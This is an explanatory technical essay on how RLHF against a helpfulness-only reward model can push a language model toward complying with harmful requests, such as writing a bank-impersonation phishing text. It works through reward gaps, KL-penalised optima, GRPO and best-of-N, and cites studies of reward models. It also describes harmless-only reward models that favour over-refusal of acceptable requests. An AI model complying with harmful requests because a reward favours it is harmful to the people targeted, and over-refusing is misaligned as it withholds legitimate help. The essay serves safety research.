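# How optimising a language model against a helpfulness reward can raise its compliance with harmful requests

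## The training loop, and why a helpfulness reward can favour compliance

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the stage of training that turns a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and training adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. If the people judged only helpfulness, a response that helps with something the developer wants the assistant to refuse can score higher than a refusal. Training on these scores can make the language model more likely to carry out harmful requests.

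Other faults can also make a model comply with harmful requests. A reward may take account of harm but measure it badly, so that heavy optimisation produces unsafe responses that score as safe. A model may also stop refusing some harmful requests while training on mathematics or code, even when the training data contains no harmful requests. A reward that leaves harm out is the easiest case to follow because the problem is visible in a single comparison.

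Suppose a user asks for a text message that impersonates a bank to get people's passwords. One response declines in a sentence or two to help with fraud. The other is the message, well written and ready to send. A rater who sees both and is asked only which is more helpful to the user will usually pick the message, because it does what the user asked. If asked which is less harmful, the rater will usually pick the refusal.

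### From comparisons to a score

The training loop uses choices like that one as data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. They then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick one of two responses at every turn.

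A reward model then learns from the pairs. It is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number: the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which takes its name from two statisticians:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 2.2 points higher, the chance is 90%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made; the loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. So if nine raters in ten choose the fraudulent message over the refusal, and the reward model fits them exactly, the message's reward is ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than the refusal's.

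Only differences enter the formula. Add five points to every response to a prompt and the fit stays the same, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero by hand, shifting the scores so that their contractors' own demonstrations averaged nought. A reward of 3 means nothing on its own. What does have a meaning is how far one response to a prompt stands above another, and for harmful requests the difference of interest is the *reward gap*:

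reward gap = (average reward of compliant responses) − (average reward of refusals)

Training pushes the model towards compliance when the gap is positive and towards refusal when it is negative, and the size of the gap determines how strong the push is. If the reward comes only from helpfulness judgements, with no data on which responses are harmful (a *helpful-only reward*), there is no reason to expect a negative gap.

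### Sampling, scoring and the update

The language model being trained is called the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference policy*, is kept for comparison.

In each round of the loop, the policy receives a batch of prompts and samples a response to each. The reward model scores every response. An update rule then shifts the policy's weights so that responses that scored better than expected become more likely and the rest less likely, and the loop repeats with the next batch. No person reads these responses. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels, and Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data plus 369,000 that a language model had written. The reward model alone determines the value of each response, even for kinds of request that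 no rater ever saw.

Both groups used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to update their models. In PPO, another network estimates how much reward to expect at each point in a response, and the update is based on the difference between that estimate and the actual reward. PPO also clips the update, which removes any benefit from moving a word's probability far from its previous value in a single step.

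Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later alternative, does not need the extra network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average, usually dividing the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose four of eight responses to the bank request comply and four refuse. If the compliant ones score higher, training makes all four more likely and the refusals less likely. When scores vary little within each kind, dividing by the spread gives a small gap between the two kinds as much effect as a large one, so the sign of the gap can matter much more than its size.

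Left to itself, either rule would carry the policy wherever the reward model's output is highest, including into strange text on which that output is worthless. To restrain this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

objective = average reward − λ × KL distance

The *KL distance* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over responses y that the policy samples, of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy's probability for the response and π_ref the reference policy's. Its unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gave. If the reference policy gives a certain answer one time in twenty and the policy always gives it, the KL distance on that prompt is ln 20, about 3 nats. (It is not a true distance,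 since swapping the two models changes the result.)

The weight λ is the *KL coefficient*. Its inverse, β = 1/λ, is the *optimisation strength*. A large β means a weak penalty, so training pushes the policy further towards high reward. Notation varies between papers. In their objective, Ouyang and colleagues use β for the penalty weight, which is λ here.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without the scale of the reward. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 (a β of 1,000), and their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the start. The penalty was therefore typically less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose a response with a 0.1-point lead 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

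They also noticed that, for much of training, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL distance, written d. They explained that a small step away from the reference policy changes the reward in proportion to the step, but the KL distance in proportion to the square of the step. Plots against d are therefore easier to read than plots against KL distance, and d is the usual measure of how far training has gone.

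*Harmful compliance* is real assistance with a request that the developer's rules require the assistant to refuse. Its rate is the share of such requests that receive real assistance. The reward gap is a property of the reward, and it affects the policy's harmful compliance through optimisation, so a positive gap may have had little effect on the policy's behaviour early in a run.

### How the gap becomes positive

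The most obvious cause is an instruction to put the user first, which OpenAI gave its labellers in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues saw that their criteria conflict when a user requests something potentially harmful. For the training data, they had labellers prioritise helpfulness, so the reward model learned that priority. For the final evaluations of the policy, they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead, "since this is what we really care about".

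The team put helpfulness first partly because teaching a model to overrule its user involved design decisions that they preferred to leave for later. Whether a text does harm also depends on how it is used, since someone may want toxic sentences to train a toxicity filter. Earlier in the project, labellers had marked whether outputs were potentially harmful, but the team dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how people would use the text. Labellers still took biased or toxic language into account, using the guidance they had and their own judgement, so harm did affect the resulting reward. But they ranked it below helpfulness, which is enough to make the gap positive on a request like the bank message. The team wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of the finished models was that they mostly did as the user said, even where that could lead to real harm.

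A positive gap can arise without any such instruction, from comparisons that contain no harmful prompts. Every pair then trains the reward model to give the higher score to the response that does more of what the user wanted, and no pair shows an exception. When a harmful prompt turns up later in the loop, the reward model scores responses to it in the same way. Data can drift this way without anyone deciding that it should. In the first phase of their project, Bai and colleagues collected 42,000 red-teaming comparisons (from conversations in which crowdworkers try to provoke harmful responses) and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. In the last phase, with new models going out to the crowdworkers about once a week, they collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming ones.

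There is some direct evidence of what happens when a reward model is trained without harm data. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined two versions of a small open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They had GPT-4 Turbo tag about 160,000 pairs of dialogues for 19 features, including harmlessness and eloquence, and then regressed reward on the tags. The earlier version, trained on web question answering, summaries and synthetic instructions but no dataset aimed at safety, gave harmless text 0.85 points less than harmful text, other features being equal. The sign is what the argument predicts, although this difference isn't quite a reward gap, since a response can be harmless without being a refusal.

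Refusals also lose points on innocent requests. The instructions that Bai and colleagues gave their helpfulness raters include an example in which a user asks the price of a flight. A reply that only explains that it can't search the internet is rated as good, but less helpful than one that also gives a rough estimate. This is sensible advice for flight prices, but over thousands of comparisons it trains the reward model to give low scores to all responses that begin by declining.

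A reward model can give a non-answer a low score even when the alternative is wrong. One test item in the same work is a question about how American presidential elections work. The item's writers considered the better response to be an apology for not knowing and a suggestion to try Google. The worse one is a confident explanation with mistakes in it, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models strongly favoured the confident explanation, even though they had trained on harmlessness comparisons as well as helpfulness ones. This is a single extreme case, since humans wrote both responses and Bai and colleagues suspected that the bad one was unlike anything in the training data.

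### Testing a reward on the quality it left out

Bai and colleagues tested how well a reward model trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness judges the other quality. They trained reward models (which they call preference models) on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points, and measured each model's accuracy on both kinds of test pair. Models trained on one kind alone did "significantly worse than chance" on the other.

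A reward model that had learned nothing about harm would get about half of the harmlessness pairs right. The models trained on helpfulness data alone fell well below half, which means that their scores did carry information about harm, but with the sign reversed. More often than not, they gave the higher reward to the response that red-teamers had picked as more harmful. Poor measurement of helpfulness does not explain this. In a separate check, reward models trained on helpfulness data alone predicted raters' helpfulness choices with very accurate probabilities, slightly more accurate than those from models trained on mixed data. Policies trained on helpfulness alone turned out to be far easier to red-team.

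The test is limited evidence about the reward gap because many red-teaming pairs compare two bad answers or two evasions, so accuracy on them only loosely measures a preference between compliance and refusal. In a more recent and more direct experiment, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on the public version of the Anthropic data. They started with six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each one separately on the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part and both together, with three random seeds for each.

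They then ran the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known right choice. For requests that an assistant should refuse, the right choice is the refusal. The benchmark also includes harmless requests that contain alarming words, where the right choice is to answer. The table gives the share of pairs in which the right response scored higher; choosing at random would give 50%.

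| Kind of request | Right response | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Refuse | 0.22% | 95.78% | 41.56% |
| Offensive | Refuse | 18.67% | 99.00% | 87.00% |
| From the Do-Not-Answer set | Refuse | 11.15% | 88.73% | 31.17% |
| From XSTest, to refuse | Refuse | 11.51% | 98.67% | 86.08% |
| From XSTest, harmless but alarming | Answer | 91.36% | 5.76% | 63.91% |

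The 18 helpful-only models each judged 100 pairs with dangerous requests, so the first figure in their column, 0.22%, is about four judgements in 1,800. In all the others, the dangerous answer scored higher than the refusal. These counts don't measure how much higher it scored, but a lead this consistent leaves little doubt that the dangerous answers scored higher on average.

The harmless-only models make the opposite error. On harmless requests with alarming words, they scored the refusal higher about 94% of the time, and a policy trained on such a reward would move towards *over-refusal*, the refusal of acceptable requests. One set of models had learned to favour answering and the other to favour refusing, but neither had learned which requests to answer and which to refuse.

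Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the models. For each objective, they selected the 10% of neurons that were most active on the relevant data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons that belonged to only one objective lowered accuracy by little more than a point at most.

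They also argue that each objective's neurons suppress the other objective. When they silenced the helpfulness neurons in the helpful-only models, accuracy on harmlessness tasks rose by about 5 points on average, and accuracy on the dangerous requests rose from 0.22% to roughly 14%. Noisier scores could also explain these gains. Silencing neurons pushed all the scores towards zero, and a model that starts out almost always wrong will drift towards 50% accuracy as its scores get noisier, whatever the neurons did before.

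Their last experiment provides stronger evidence. They copied the shared neurons' activity into the mixed models, once from the helpful-only models and once from the harmless-only ones, and checked whether the two changes moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or opposite directions (−1). Noise alone should move accuracy in the same direction both times, and random neurons tended to do so, averaging +0.375 on harmlessness tasks. The shared neurons averaged −0.5 on those tasks. On helpfulness tasks they averaged −0.039, which is close to no pattern, so the evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict inside the network is decent for judgements about harm but weak for helpfulness tasks.

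It is unclear how much of this applies to larger reward models. Bai and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, and training on one quality alone still produced the reversal. Their larger models were, however, much less sensitive to the exact proportions of a mixture. The results in the table's helpful-only column are therefore more likely to hold for large models than those in the mixed column.

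### When refusal scores higher

A helpfulness reward does not have to favour compliance. In their detailed instructions, Bai and colleagues told helpfulness raters that the assistant should not condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and that, faced with a highly inappropriate request, "it should politely refuse". A rater who follows these instructions picks the refusal over the bank message. With enough such choices in the data, the gap on requests of that kind turns negative, even without a separate harmlessness dataset.

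Yet the helpful-only models in the table learned from those same raters' comparisons, and they almost never ranked a refusal of a dangerous request first. The instruction probably seldom applied, because people in the helpfulness task brought essays to edit and plans to discuss, while attempts to get something harmful out of the model went into the other dataset. With hardly any comparisons involving harmful requests, a rule about them would have had little effect on the reward model.

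The gap also depends on the quality of the two responses, since it is a difference of averages. A flat "I can't answer that" is easy to outscore. Bai and colleagues hoped the model would instead act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with the request and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. A rater who cares only about helpfulness might well prefer that reply to a clumsy or mistaken attempt at compliance. The model could learn little about such replies from their data, because the red-teamers always picked the more harmful response and so never identified a good refusal.

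Adding harmlessness comparisons is the more dependable way to make the coefficient on harmlessness positive. After the OpenAssistant reward model that Revel and colleagues studied was trained further on both the helpful and harmless parts of the Anthropic data, that coefficient rose from −0.85 to +2.09, on a scale where rewards ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Refusing now raised the reward as well. In 26% of the pairs, the model still gave the higher score to the response that the human had rejected. Some of these disagreements may be due to labelling errors. Where the model had disagreed with the human's choice both before and after this training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the model had agreed both times.

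Even when its training data includes harmlessness comparisons, a reward model can favour refusal for some kinds of harmful request and compliance for others. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models scored the refusal higher on 87% of the offensive requests but on only 42% of the dangerous ones, which is still below chance. A developer who tested these models only on rude jokes and slurs would have found little to worry about.

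## How stronger optimisation turns a reward gap into harmful compliance

The effect of a positive reward gap on harmful compliance depends on the optimisation strength β. If the policy maximises the penalised objective exactly, harmful compliance rises slowly at first, then steeply, as β grows.

### The policy with the highest penalised reward

Take a single prompt x. The objective is the average reward minus λ times the KL distance. Multiplying it by β = 1/λ does not change which policy does best. Both terms are averages over the responses that the policy samples, so they combine into the average of

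βr(x, y) − ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

This equals the average of −ln(π(y|x) / w(y|x)), where w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(βr(x, y)). The numbers w(y|x) don't add up to one, but dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

β times the objective equals ln Z(x) minus the KL divergence of π from π_β. Since ln Z(x) is the same for every policy, the objective is highest when the divergence is smallest. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π_β are identical, so π_β is the only optimal policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof.

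The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(β × reward), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s for problems with KL penalties. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

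Z(x) cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the resulting ratio to explain why a faulty reward leads a model to favour worse outputs:

π_β(A) / π_β(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) × exp(β(r(A) − r(B)))

In the bank example, the fraudulent message scored about 2.2 points higher than the refusal. Since exp(2.2) is about 9, optimisation at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the message relative to the refusal by 9. The factor is 81 at β = 2 and 729 at β = 3. Stronger optimisation therefore exaggerates the raters' nine-to-one preference.

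### Predicting the drift from the reference policy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to work out how optimisation changes the frequency of a behaviour. The paper studies sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but states its results for any bounded measure g(x, y) of a response. Harmful compliance can be measured this way by setting g to 1 if the response gives real assistance with a harmful request and 0 if it does not. The mathematics carries over unchanged, but applying the results to harmful compliance is an inference, because the paper includes no experiments on harmful requests.

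Their main theorem gives the difference in the average of g between the reference policy and the optimum:

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is over responses from the reference policy. It is positive if responses with a high g tend to have above-average weights exp(βr), and negative if their weights tend to be below average. The result follows because the average of g under π_β is the reference policy's average of g × exp(βr) divided by Z, the reference policy's average weight. Subtracting the reference policy's average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z.

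The right-hand side depends only on the reward and the reference policy. In principle, a developer could therefore sample responses from that policy, score them, and predict the direction of drift before training.

If every response either complies or refuses, the theorem reduces to a comparison of two averages. Let p be the reference policy's rate of compliance on the prompt, m₁ the average weight of its compliant responses and m₀ the average weight of its refusals. Then

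change in compliance = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

Optimisation multiplies the odds of compliance, p / (1 − p), by m₁ / m₀, so compliance rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would stop optimisation from making a behaviour more common.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the average weights depend only on the average rewards, and

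change in compliance ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

Under light optimisation, then, the sign of the reward gap determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less frequent. Similarly, if the covariance between g and the reward is positive on average over a set of prompts, every β up to some threshold makes the behaviour more frequent on average. The theorem doesn't give the size of that threshold.

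### From 1% to 92%

In the simplest case, all compliant responses to a prompt have the same reward, all refusals have the same reward, and the two differ by Δ. The ratio m₁ / m₀ is then exp(βΔ). Taking logarithms of the odds gives

log-odds of compliance = log-odds under the reference policy + βΔ

Suppose the reference policy complies with a request 1% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 99 and the log-odds are −4.6. Let Δ be 1, which means raters choose compliance 73% of the time.

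| β | Compliance | KL distance on this prompt (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| 7 | 92% | 3.9 | 1.98 |

The log-odds of compliance rise linearly with β, but the rate of compliance follows an S-shaped curve. This follows from a lemma by Shapira and colleagues that the slope of a behaviour's rate at any β equals the behaviour's covariance with the reward under the policy at that β. In this example the slope is Δ × p(1 − p), where p is now the current rate of compliance. At 1% compliance, a unit of β adds about one percentage point. At 50%, the slope is 25 points per unit. The slope falls again as compliance nears 100% because few refusals are left to replace.

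Compliance reaches 50% when βΔ equals 4.6, which is how far the starting log-odds are below zero. If the reference policy complied only 0.1% of the time, βΔ would have to reach 6.9, and at 0.01% it would have to reach 9.2. Each tenfold cut in the starting rate adds only about 2.3 to the required βΔ. Training a model to refuse firmly before reinforcement learning delays the rise in compliance, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the odds of refusal.

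Shapira and colleagues write that a base policy confident in its own knowledge "effectively eliminates the amplification effect", because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This is true at moderate β, but a large enough β overcomes any starting rate above zero when the gap is positive and rewards are constant within each class, because the ratio m₁ / m₀ then grows exponentially with β.

For a given starting rate, compliance at the optimum depends only on the product βΔ, so if the gap is halved, β must double to give the same compliance. With the β of 1,000 that Bai and colleagues used, a gap of 0.01 points would raise compliance from 1% to 99.6% at the optimum, although raters would choose the compliant response only 50.25% of the time.

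A result this extreme comes from the objective and doesn't require a faulty training algorithm. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that when the KL penalty is weak enough, the distribution training aims for is commonly concentrated on a narrow set of responses.

The curve looks less abrupt when plotted against d instead of β, so the slow rise followed by a sudden one is partly due to the choice of horizontal axis. The first 0.10 of d adds 1.7 percentage points, or 17 points per unit, compared with an average of about 46 points per unit over the whole range. Against β, the steepest part of the curve is 25 times as steep as the start.

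### Why near-certain refusal slows the first steps

β indexes a family of finished policies, one for each strength of penalty. A training run approaches one of them in small steps, and the steps have a slow start of their own.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the average effect of GRPO, without the KL penalty, on a policy with two kinds of answer. The paper studies programs that pass or fail a test, but its equations also describe compliance and refusal. Let p be the current rate of compliance. A single update changes the log-odds of compliance in proportion to p(1 − p), because when one kind of answer is rare, the policy seldom samples it and gets little signal from comparing the two. Converting the change in log-odds into a change in p multiplies it by p(1 − p) again.

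GRPO offsets some of this by dividing by the spread of rewards, which is small when nearly all the answers are alike. If all compliant answers have one reward and all refusals a lower one, the result is

speed of change in p ∝ (p(1 − p))^(3/2)

The division cancels the size of the gap out of the equation. Compliance rises less than a hundredth as fast at 1% as it does at 50%. Solving the equation for a model that starts at 1% shows that reaching 10% takes nearly three quarters of the steps needed to reach 50%. Training would never raise the compliance of a model that complied exactly 0% of the time, since there would be no compliant answer to reinforce.

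These figures are averages over all the answers the policy could give. A real training run samples only a few answers per prompt. When the compliance rate is 1%, most of these small samples contain no compliant answer, which further delays the rise in compliance.

Rad and colleagues also tested whether the sign of the reward signal determines the direction of training. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose as long as correct programs were more likely than incorrect ones to be marked as passing, and fell once incorrect programs were more likely to pass. The switch happened where the theory predicts. These experiments involved no harmful requests, but they show that when a reward favours the wrong class of answer, GRPO can move a model towards that class in practice.

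### How a few answers can outweigh the average

In practice, responses of the same kind vary in reward. As β grows, the exponential weights increasingly favour those with the highest rewards, so a policy can become more compliant at a small β and less compliant at a large one, or the reverse.

Suppose every refusal has a reward of 1, while 99% of compliant responses are poor attempts with a reward of 0 and 1% are excellent answers with a reward of 3. The average compliant reward is 0.03, so the reward gap is −0.97, and light optimisation makes the model safer. Compliance falls from 1% to about 0.4% at β = 1.3. It then rises, returning to 1% by about β = 2.25 and reaching 4% at β = 3, 23% at β = 4 and 69% at β = 5. At β = 5, each excellent answer has about 22,000 times the weight of a refusal, which more than makes up for excellent answers being only one in 10,000 responses under the reference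 policy.

Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible with an example in the opposite direction. The unwanted responses all score 1 and a few of the good ones score far higher, so light optimisation makes the unwanted behaviour more common but strong optimisation suppresses it. The equivalent for harmful requests would be a few refusals that score far higher than compliant replies, perhaps like the "hostage negotiator" replies that Bai and colleagues hoped for.

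It is not known which direction is more common in practice. Refusals tend to be short and similar, so their rewards probably vary less than those of compliant answers, which range from clumsy to expert. If so, the highest rewards would more often go to compliant answers. This is a guess about typical reward models, and a developer would have to check it for each one.

The reversal can be hard to detect by sampling. A developer who scored 100 compliant responses to the prompt in the example would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the excellent ones. Without them, the average gap would be clearly negative and the prediction for small β would be right, but the sample would contain no evidence of the reversal. The covariance theorem is exact for every β, but sample estimates of the covariance become unreliable at the values of β where the rare responses start to dominate.

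The probability of a score may fall more slowly than any exponential as the score rises. Z is then infinite for every positive β, and the objective has no optimum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the error in a reward has a tail this heavy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high rewards, even with a KL penalty, while their true quality hardly improves.

### Best-of-N

A developer can also optimise against a reward model without training, by sampling N responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. N then sets the strength of optimisation, as β does in training. A counterpart of the covariance theorem describes the sampler's actual behaviour, without assuming that training reaches an optimum.

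Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. A response at the median has a U of 0.5, and the best possible response has a U of 1. If no two responses tie, a response wins only when the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of y by N × U(y)^(N−1). The change in a behaviour is therefore

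change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

with the covariance again over responses from the reference policy. Compliance rises if compliant responses have the higher average of U^(N−1).

Best-of-N selection weights a response only by its rank. If all the compliant responses outscore all the refusals, a gap of a hundredth of a point has the same effect as a gap of ten points. A reference policy that complies 1% of the time then reaches a compliance rate of 1 − 0.99^N, which is 9.6% for N = 10, 50% for N = 69 and 92% for N = 250. Selection also can't multiply the probability of any response by more than N, whereas exp(βr) has no such limit. With N = 4, compliance can therefore rise from 1% to at most 4%.

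The effect of best-of-N on compliance also reverses as N grows. In the example with a few excellent answers, compliance falls from 1% to 0.03% at N = 2, because a refusal almost always scores higher than a poor attempt. It returns to 1% at about N = 100 and reaches 9.5% at N = 1,000.

Researchers often compute the KL distance of best-of-N from the reference policy as ln N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the model gives two answers equally often and one scores higher. The true distance levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. The distance also levels off for compliance and refusal if rewards are constant within each class. Starting from a 1% compliance rate, it can never exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats. At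 N = 250 it is just under 4.0 nats, while the formula gives 4.5, so a plot using the formula would make best-of-N look further from the reference policy than it is.

Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N to test their theory on sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Several public reward models scored the replies, and agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-N on responses from a different model. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had scored higher.

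The same reward model measured the gap and selected the highest-scoring responses, so some of this agreement between theory and experiment is built in. However, the test also showed that a gap measured on one model's responses predicted the drift in another model's responses. Tone may also have confounded the results. Shapira and colleagues produced the two sets of replies with different instructions, one telling the model to support the user and the other to be accurate, so a reward model may have responded to differences in tone as well as in substance.

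### What the derivation assumes

The formula for π_β describes the optimal policy, but a training run may stop well short of the optimum, and this is likely when the penalty is as weak as the one Bai and colleagues used. At β = 1,000, the optimal policy would put almost all its probability on the highest-scoring responses to each prompt, and in practice the length of the run probably limits the policy's movement more than λ does. The sign of the reward gap may still predict whether compliance rises or falls, but β is then a poor predictor of how much it changes.

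More training steps might not help. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied REINFORCE, the method on which PPO and GRPO build. They constructed a single-prompt case where the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. During training, the average reward rises at every step, but the probability of the best response first falls almost to zero. Updates move a response in proportion to its current probability, so a common, fairly good response can gain probability faster than a rarer, better one. The number of steps needed to come close to the optimum then grows exponentially with the precision required. This happens even with a KL penalty and with exact gradients, which remove all sampling noise.

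They constructed a worst case for a proof, but they expect the problem to appear in practice too. It most directly affects reversals through the reward tail, which depend on very rare answers becoming common. If training first suppresses those answers, a reversal that the formula predicts may come much later or not at all during the run.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose periodically replacing the reference policy with the latest copy of the trained policy, and they cite DeepSeek's training as an example. In the formula, each round multiplies the weights by exp(βr) again, so K rounds at strength β reach the same policy as one round at strength Kβ. With a reward gap of 1 and initial compliance of 1%, seven rounds at β = 1 raise compliance to 92%. On that prompt, each round moves the policy at most about 0.12 nats from its latest reference, but the final policy is 3.9 nats from the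 original. Judging by the KL coefficient alone would underestimate the optimisation strength sevenfold.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can change its answers to one request without affecting its answers to any other. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one request can change the answers to others, including requests that never appear in the training data. The formula does not cover those requests. It can also be wrong about requests that do appear, because an update that lowers refusal on one request may also lower it on a similar request where the reward gap is negative.

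Finally, the reward has to stay fixed. Developers often retrain the reward model on comparisons of newer responses, as Bai and colleagues did, and each version can have a different gap. If the developer also resets the reference policy to the latest model each time, the rounds' contributions to the log-odds add up. A round with βΔ = 3 followed by one with βΔ = −3 would then return compliance to its starting level, if both rounds reached their optimum and rewards were constant within each class. Without a reset, the last reward model alone would determine the optimum, and earlier ones would affect compliance only if training had not yet reached it.

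## Why overall quality can peak and then fall while the reward keeps rising

A policy that complies with more harmful requests can still be better overall, because the same training also makes it more helpful with other requests. This gain in helpfulness may outweigh the added harm early in a run but not later. The reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when overall quality starts to fall.

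This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The law is better known in a shorter form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score. This score is called a *proxy reward* because it stands in for a better measure of quality, the *gold reward*. *Over-optimisation* is training past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

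In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy has diverged from what the developer wants.

Two faults in a reward can make overall quality peak and then fall while the reward keeps rising. If the reward leaves out harm, compliance with harmful requests can grow from the first training step, and overall quality falls once the added harm outweighs the added helpfulness. If the reward measures harm imperfectly, training may well reduce harm at first. With more optimisation, the policy increasingly produces responses that the reward model overrates, and some of those may be harmful.

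### A worked example of a peak

Adding ordinary requests to the log-odds example shows how a reward that leaves harm out produces a peak. Suppose that on ordinary requests the reward measures helpfulness perfectly, and that across the reference policy's responses it follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a variance of 1. Multiplying that curve by exp(βr) and rescaling it gives the same curve moved up by β. On these requests, the optimal policy at strength β is therefore β points more helpful on average than the reference policy, at a KL distance of β²/2 nats. On harmful requests, compliance starts at 1% and compliant responses score one point more than refusals, as before.

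Say the developer values the policy at its gain in helpfulness minus 10 times its rate of harmful compliance.

| β (also the gain in helpfulness) | KL distance on ordinary requests (nats) | Harmful compliance | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 11% | 1.40 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 60% | −1.00 |
| 6.7 | 22.4 | 89% | −2.21 |
| 12 | 72 | 99.9% | 2.01 |

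The reward rises from each row to the next on both kinds of request, and compliance with harmful requests rises with it. Between β = 0 and β = 1, the policy gains a full point of helpfulness while the extra compliance lowers overall value by 0.17 points, so overall value rises. It peaks at a β of about 2.5, where a little more optimisation adds as much harm as help. By β = 4.4, the policy is worth no more than the reference policy. Measurement error did not contribute to the fall, because the reward measured helpfulness perfectly throughout.

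Whether overall value peaks depends on how much weight the developer gives to harm. Compliance with harmful requests rises by at most 25 percentage points per unit of β. If the developer considers full compliance as bad as losing less than 4 points of helpfulness, the added harm never outweighs the added help, and overall value keeps rising. If the developer considers it as bad as losing more than about 101 points, overall value falls from the first step.

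At large β, the value rises again. The policy already complies with nearly every harmful request, so more optimisation adds little harm, but helpfulness keeps growing because a Gaussian has no maximum. At β = 12, the value is higher than at its earlier peak, although the policy refuses only about one harmful request in 1,600. Few developers would accept that policy, which suggests that a fixed penalty per harmful answer poorly describes what they want. The second rise may also never happen in a real assistant, because its helpfulness has a limit.

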